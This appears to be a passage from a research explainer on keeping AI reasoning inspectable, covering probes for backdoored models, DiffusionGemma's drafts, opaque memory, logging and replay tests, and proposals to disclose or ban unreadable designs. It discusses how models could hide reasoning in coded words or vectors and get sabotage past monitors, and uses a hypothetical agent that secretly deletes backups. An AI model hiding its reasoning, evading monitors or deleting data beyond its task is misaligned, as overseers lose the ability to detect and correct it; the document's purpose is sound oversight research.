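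The probe might detect only that the model has read T, which is a simpler explanation than that it detects immoral reasoning. T was present in one group and absent from the other both when Ramjee trained the probe and when he tested it. The signal would also fade if the model gradually lost track of T. Repeating the test with a third trigger that appears equally often but changes nothing would help distinguish the two explanations.

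An inspector who saved only the last thought would learn much less than one who saved the first. Ramjee cautions that misalignment may look different in larger models, in agents, and when aims arise without a deliberate backdoor.

### DiffusionGemma's readable drafts

A model can do a lot of computation between finished words and still leave intermediate states that people can partly read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that writes a whole block of text at once. The model starts with random tokens and revises the block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the possible tokens, much like a soft token.

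If only the finished text counts as readable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model it is based on. If the drafts and vectors between rounds also count as readable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4 26B's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the 608,016 figure to about a third.

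To test whether the vectors count as readable, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information in them. At each position, they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens, or of only the tokens with a probability above 3%. With either restriction, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests.

They then compared the remaining tokens with the model's final text for 800 users' prompts. With the 3% limit, more than 85% of the tokens were guesses at a word in the final text or something similar nearby, even in the earliest rounds. When they always kept eight tokens, many had no clear connection to the text, especially in later rounds. These were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the tokens carried hidden reasoning.

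In one case, the model used a number that its final text didn't contain. It had to continue a number sequence in which each term depended on earlier ones, and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A person could easily work out the missing digit because the instruction explains the code. But a model could also use a draft to work out something that nobody could guess from the final text.

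An engineer can't recover the drafts exactly from the finished text alone, because the model starts from random tokens and samples new ones as it goes. They would need the random seed or saved copies of the drafts. But the model starts each new block with only the prompt and the finished text, so an aim that exists only in the drafts would disappear at the end of a block. An aim could affect the next block only if it left some trace in the text or came from the weights.

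In tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's text, DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma 4, even though it wrote less reasoning. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be partly because its answers in these tests ran over many blocks. They also note that its design pushes the vectors towards word embeddings. A different design, or heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, could make its internal states much harder to read.

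### Can probes replace readable reasoning?

Sheffield and colleagues welcome the DiffusionGemma research but doubt that analysis of a model's internals can fully replace a readable chain of thought. They expect such analysis to work less well as models grow. Their organisation, Redwood Research, warns in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that recurrence through unreadable vectors, or agents using such vectors to send each other messages, could rapidly make models much harder to monitor.

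In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly advises developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, all else being equal, until interpretability methods offer comparable insight.

The hint experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since a probe often did better than a monitor that read the text. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, so they could run every question with and without the hint, label thousands of examples and train the probe on them. The cloud-bill company has no such labels for an aim that nobody has thought of. Someone reading a chain of thought might notice a plan to delete backups without looking for one, but there is no reason to expect a probe trained to detect reliance on hints to respond to that plan.

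Redwood's expectation about larger models is also only a forecast. The hint experiment used models with one billion parameters, and Ramjee's model had 124 million. Testing the forecast would require comparing probes across models of very different sizes, preferably with both written and latent reasoning.

Relying on written reasoning also has problems, according to *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else. The writing on the board gives the person what they need to continue, but it doesn't have to explain how they got there.

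Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A program that calculates the Catalan numbers writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. It needs the first five numbers to get the sixth, but they don't show which formula it used. A different program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52 and still arrive at the right answer, but someone who didn't know about the added 10 would misunderstand every number.

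They think the same could happen with words, so a model might use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something else. But they also think training on human writing may encourage models to use words in roughly their normal senses, as Korbak and colleagues expect by default.

This argument weakens the case for trusting written reasoning as an explanation, but not for requiring it, because even a coded note has to appear in the text, where an engineer can change it and see what happens. If the agent wrote "old backups are the easiest saving" at step 40, the engineer can delete that sentence, along with any later text that repeats it, and let the agent continue. If the agent still deletes the backups, the sentence probably wasn't needed, even if it looked revealing.

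### Looking for the reason behind the deletions

Suppose the agent starts deleting backups at step 260 and its log gives no reason. With an ordinary transformer, the engineer could train a probe on other runs, some of which ended with deleted backups, and apply it to the cache rebuilt from this run's log. If the probe responds only when the agent reads about backups, the weights may be recreating the preference each time. If it also responds at step 150, while the agent is renaming a server and has read nothing about backups for 50 steps, that would be better evidence of an aim carried in the cache. The rhyme experiment shows that a plan can stay in the cache for a few words, but none of these studies measured whether one lasts for 50 steps.

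The same approach works for a state-space model, but its fixed-size state can lose information, as it did in Yang and colleagues' retrieval test. The state might lose an arbitrary choice in the same way but keep one that the invoices continue to support. The retrieval test doesn't show whether this happens, because the models only had to recall something they had read, rather than a decision of their own.

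If the agent uses continuous thoughts, its log might contain only "Next: list snapshots". If the engineer can regenerate the thoughts that came before this line, Ramjee's results suggest looking at the earliest ones first. The logit lens might turn them into words such as "snapshots" and "cheap", as it sometimes recovered numbers from a calculation in the maths problems. It might also produce nothing useful, as happened with the everyday questions.

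With opaque memory, the preference could already be present when the session starts. The engineer can test this without reading the vectors, by rerunning the session several times with the memory cleared. If the deletions stop, something in the memory contributed to them. To find out what, the engineer would have to read the vectors or trace them back through earlier sessions. Sheffield and colleagues consider opaque memory somewhat less concerning than Coconut's continuous thoughts because it feeds back more slowly. But opaque memory could be the greater problem for an aim that persists between sessions, because the aim can reach sessions whose logs don't show where it came from.

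A more direct experiment would give agents a known preference, let them work for hundreds of steps without mentioning it, and ask inspectors to find it. Some agents would get the preference from a document, some from training and some from evidence they found during the task. Comparing agents that use written reasoning, continuous thoughts or opaque memory would show how long each kind of aim lasts and how often inspectors miss it. The studies of rhymes, secret numbers, hints and backdoors measured neither over a long run.

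## What would have to be stored or disclosed to keep carried state open to inspection?

Most tests an engineer might run on the cloud-bill agent start from a saved run, and a transcript of the visible messages is rarely enough. The company therefore has to decide what to save before anything goes wrong.

### What each design requires

| Design | What the company has to keep |
|---|---|
| Key-value cache or state-space hidden state | Every token in order, including hidden prompts, hidden reasoning and any summary that replaced older text; the exact weights; the serving settings |
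| Continuous thoughts without noise | All of that, plus where the model started thinking in vectors and for how many steps |
| Continuous thoughts or loops that use random numbers | All of that, plus the random seeds or the vectors themselves |
| Opaque memory | A history of every write, with the inputs and the model version behind it |
| Caches sent between agents | The full record of every agent involved, or a copy of each cache sent |

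A replay can differ from the original run if it uses different serving settings, such as the number format, the batch conditions or the rule for trimming the cache.

The weights take up the most space, but one copy serves every run. The 2.8 trillion parameters of a model like Kimi K3 take 5.6 TB at 16 bits each. A company that updates its model every month would need to store twelve copies a year. If the model kept training while in use, each agent could end up with its own weights, and the company would have to save those too, or log every update and the data behind it.

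Past copies of opaque memory have to be stored because the current copy doesn't show when a preference arrived. Suppose the agent has worked for 64 sessions and the company kept a copy of its memory after each one. The engineer can load the copy from session 32 and see whether the agent deletes backups. If it does, they try session 16, and if it doesn't, session 48. Six tests are enough to find the session that introduced the preference, as long as it stayed in memory after that. The log of that session then shows what the agent was reading. If the company has thrown the log away, the engineer still doesn't know what caused the preference.

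### How much space the vectors take

A continuous thought of 2,560 numbers takes 5,120 bytes at two bytes per number. Storing 100,000 such thoughts takes 512 MB, compared with 187.5 KB for the same number of 15-bit tokens.

512 MB is little to store for one run, but a provider that served a million such runs a day would have to save 512 TB of vectors daily, compared with 187.5 GB of tokens. Saving only the random seed takes a few bytes per run, but an engineer would then have to regenerate the thoughts one after another, which would take more than half an hour for 100,000 thoughts at 50 a second. If the vectors are saved, the engineer already has every input and can rebuild the cache in one parallel pass.

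A cautious company could save the seed for every run and the vectors for either a sample of runs or those in which the agent can do serious damage. Where it has both, it can replay the run and compare the resulting vectors with the saved ones. If they differ by more than a rounding error, the weights or settings have changed, some inputs are missing, or someone has altered the file.

Storing carried state can let inspectors replay a run, but it doesn't make the state readable. The 512 MB file is still 256 million unlabelled numbers. The invented tokens of abstract chain of thought are also unreadable, even though logging them in full takes under 100 bytes per answer.

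### Taking one passage out

A complete record lets an engineer run experiments that don't require reading the vectors. In a removal test, the engineer restarts the agent many times from just before step 38, with and without the web page, and counts how often the backups disappear.

If the deletions stop, the page contributed to them, though it may only have triggered a tendency in the weights. Removing a page also shortens the context, so the engineer should try replacing it with a neutral page of the same length.

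If the deletions continue without the page, it wasn't necessary, but it may still have had an influence. Perhaps a manager's email at step 20 also complained about the price of storage. If either text could produce the preference by itself, removing one at a time would make both seem to have had no influence. The engineer would have to remove them together to see the effect, and with dozens of candidate passages there would soon be too many combinations to test.

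Small effects also take a lot of runs. If the agent deletes backups in a share $p_1$ of $n$ runs with the page and $p_2$ of $n$ runs without it, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 50 runs of each kind and shares of 30% and 20%, the standard error of the difference is 8.6 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 300 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

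Researchers already use similar tests. Korbak and colleagues describe changing a model's chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes, and suggest that if it seldom does, the written reasoning may be mostly for show. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, includes intervention evaluations, which make a controlled change to the model's input and check whether a monitor detects the effect on the model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and a filtering method that makes these estimates less sensitive to noise. Researchers running such evaluations know what the monitor should find because they chose the change, whereas the engineer at the cloud-bill company has to guess which passage to remove.

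### Starting again from the text alone

In a text-only restart, the engineer copies the agent at step 250. One copy continues with everything it had, while the other gets the logged text and the weights but no saved vectors or opaque memory. If the two behave differently over many runs, something outside the text was affecting the agent.

On an ordinary transformer, this test is almost useless for detecting hidden aims, because the second copy rebuilds the same cache from the same tokens. If the two copies differ by more than rounding error, the likely causes are an incomplete log, a trimmed cache or an injected vector.

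The test is more useful for agents with continuous thoughts or opaque memory, provided the engineer leaves the old thoughts out. If the restarted model generates them again, the test becomes an ordinary replay. If a copy without the old thoughts stops deleting backups, those thoughts affected that behavior, but they might have held a half-finished calculation rather than an aim. A copy that also forgets which servers it has already resized may have lost its place. A model that has always had its own thoughts to read may also behave oddly without any, so as a control, the engineer could give it thoughts from a similar run that never involved backups.

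If the copy keeps deleting backups, the text and the weights are enough to produce the behaviour. The vectors could still have held the same preference, and a person might not be able to find the aim in the text. The agent might be using ordinary words as a private code, or its weights might lead it to the same conclusion every time it sees an invoice. To check for a code, the engineer could restart the agent from a paraphrased log, as in the test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe.

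Nobody seems to have published a test that looks for an aim by restarting a long-running agent from text alone. Lorup and Matteson each compared restarts from text with restarts from a saved cache, but they were studying numerical errors. The hangman experiment by Baldelli and colleagues is closer to such a test, since the models usually lost their secret word when the program discarded their hidden reasoning.

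### What Redwood wants companies to disclose

Outsiders can't ask for the right records unless they know how a model works, and the companies that build the strongest models keep the designs secret. On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI released Astra, Redwood Research proposed three kinds of disclosure to deal with this.

Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal research prototypes. Redwood argues that it is cheaper for a company to drop a design at the prototype stage. Evaluators could check the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to tell them if any figures were false.

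Redwood also wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors, keep shared memories as vectors or receive each other's caches, because depth is a poor measure of what agents pass to one another.

It also suggests, as a supplement or an alternative, comparing how well a model performs without written reasoning with how well it performs overall. Suppose past improvements typically raised the score without written reasoning by 5 points and the overall score by 10. A new design that raised them by 8 and 10 would be shifting work out of the text, whatever its depth.

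Companies would also share evidence about how easy their models are to monitor, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Redwood sketches several stress tests. In one, a model tries to complete an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, such as cutting a cloud bill while secretly deleting backups, without a monitor catching it. The researchers start with a simple prompt, then train the model to hide better. In another, auditors get a model with a known flaw and have to identify the bad behavior, the motive behind it, what triggers it and which training caused it. Such an audit would test much of what an inspector needs to know about a carried aim, but only for aims that were deliberately planted.

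Finally, each company would publish a policy on architecture. It would explain which designs the company thinks could hide much more reasoning, what evidence would persuade it that such a design was safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to these designs.

The proposal covers models rather than individual runs. The public would learn that a company's agents had opaque memory, but someone investigating the missing backups would still need the write history of the agent involved.

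### *Loss of Oversight*

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities about how people might lose the ability to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen. One is a change in how agents store memories, from text to vectors or to weights that keep updating between sessions.

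They recommend that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, lists logging and reproducibility among neglected research areas.

The report also asks developers to state which properties their safety claims rely on, and to forecast whether those properties will last. A company might argue that its agent is safe because a monitor reads all its reasoning. That argument would no longer hold once the agent got an opaque memory. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that many of these properties aren't routinely tracked, so it's possible no one would notice the change. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning.

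The institute has since measured some of these properties in unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of them are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Ban the design or test the result?

Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from building an agent that nobody can inspect. Companies could agree not to use certain architectures, or not to use any model that fails a monitorability test. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion among safety researchers, contains good arguments for each option.

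The opening post favours a test under which companies would use a model internally only if it failed to get sophisticated sabotage past a monitor, even after researchers had tried hard to bring out its ability to do so. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice.

The best argument for this rule is that it targets the actual danger. People who think probes will make continuous thoughts readable would have to demonstrate it, and the rule wouldn't block them if they were right. The rule would also cover an ordinary transformer that had learned to do without written reasoning, which a ban on architectures would miss. A company that failed to meet the rule could improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the problem.

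A reply in the same discussion argues for a rule on architecture, mainly because a company can reject a design before it pays for training. By the time anyone can test a model, the company has paid for the training run and many people want to release it. People can then dispute every unclear point in the test method, such as how hard to push the model to misbehave, and there is strong pressure to let the model pass. Retraining from scratch is so expensive that the company would probably try a quick fix instead.

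The reply adds that sabotage tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and that evidence against a design may arrive too late. Suppose that models can do tasks that take a person one minute without writing out their reasoning, and that this time grows by 50% with each generation of ordinary models but doubles with each generation of a new design. After one generation, the ordinary models reach 1.5 minutes and the new design reaches 2, a gap that a company could attribute to better data. After four generations, the times are about 5 and 16 minutes, and by then the company may have built everything around the new design. The original poster answers that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is proof of harm.

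A rule on architecture also has to define which designs it covers. One commenter thinks this is feasible for designs whose serial depth can grow without limit, because they have a precise mathematical definition. Other cases are harder, since a ban on all continuous thoughts would rule out Coconut on GPT-2, which is shallower than a large ordinary transformer, and a strict limit on depth could rule out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose extra depth isn't used for planning. Korbak and colleagues warn more generally that firm promises to protect written reasoning in its present form could hinder better safety methods.

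For carried aims, the case for a rule on architecture is strongest with opaque memory, because a sabotage test might last a few hours and a preference could enter an agent's memory months after the agent had passed. For a moderate increase in depth, a measured test seems fairer, and the increase itself could trigger the test. The reply favors companies adopting both rules, which seems better than adopting either alone.

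### What developers have promised

Since the argument over Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. OpenAI also calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it makes for why a model is safe enough to use. But it expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent. These statements don't set a limit on depth or rule out any design.

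OpenAI's most specific policy is to avoid grading models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide reasoning that doesn't. It accidentally graded the reasoning of several models anyway, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. This is a reason to have outsiders check, since a company can break even a simple rule it wants to follow without noticing.

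Microsoft's draft code of conduct goes further by banning neuralese, but what the ban covers depends on what the company means by the word. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on architecture isn't binding, and the forum calls several of its recommendations one consideration among many. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four measures for companies to publish. It audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them covers all four.

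Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, have a firmer obligation. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they must report to the EU's AI Office on each model by the time it goes on the market, covering their evaluations, safety measures and external evaluators' findings. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If a model reasoned in continuous thoughts, complete samples could still leave out its reasoning.
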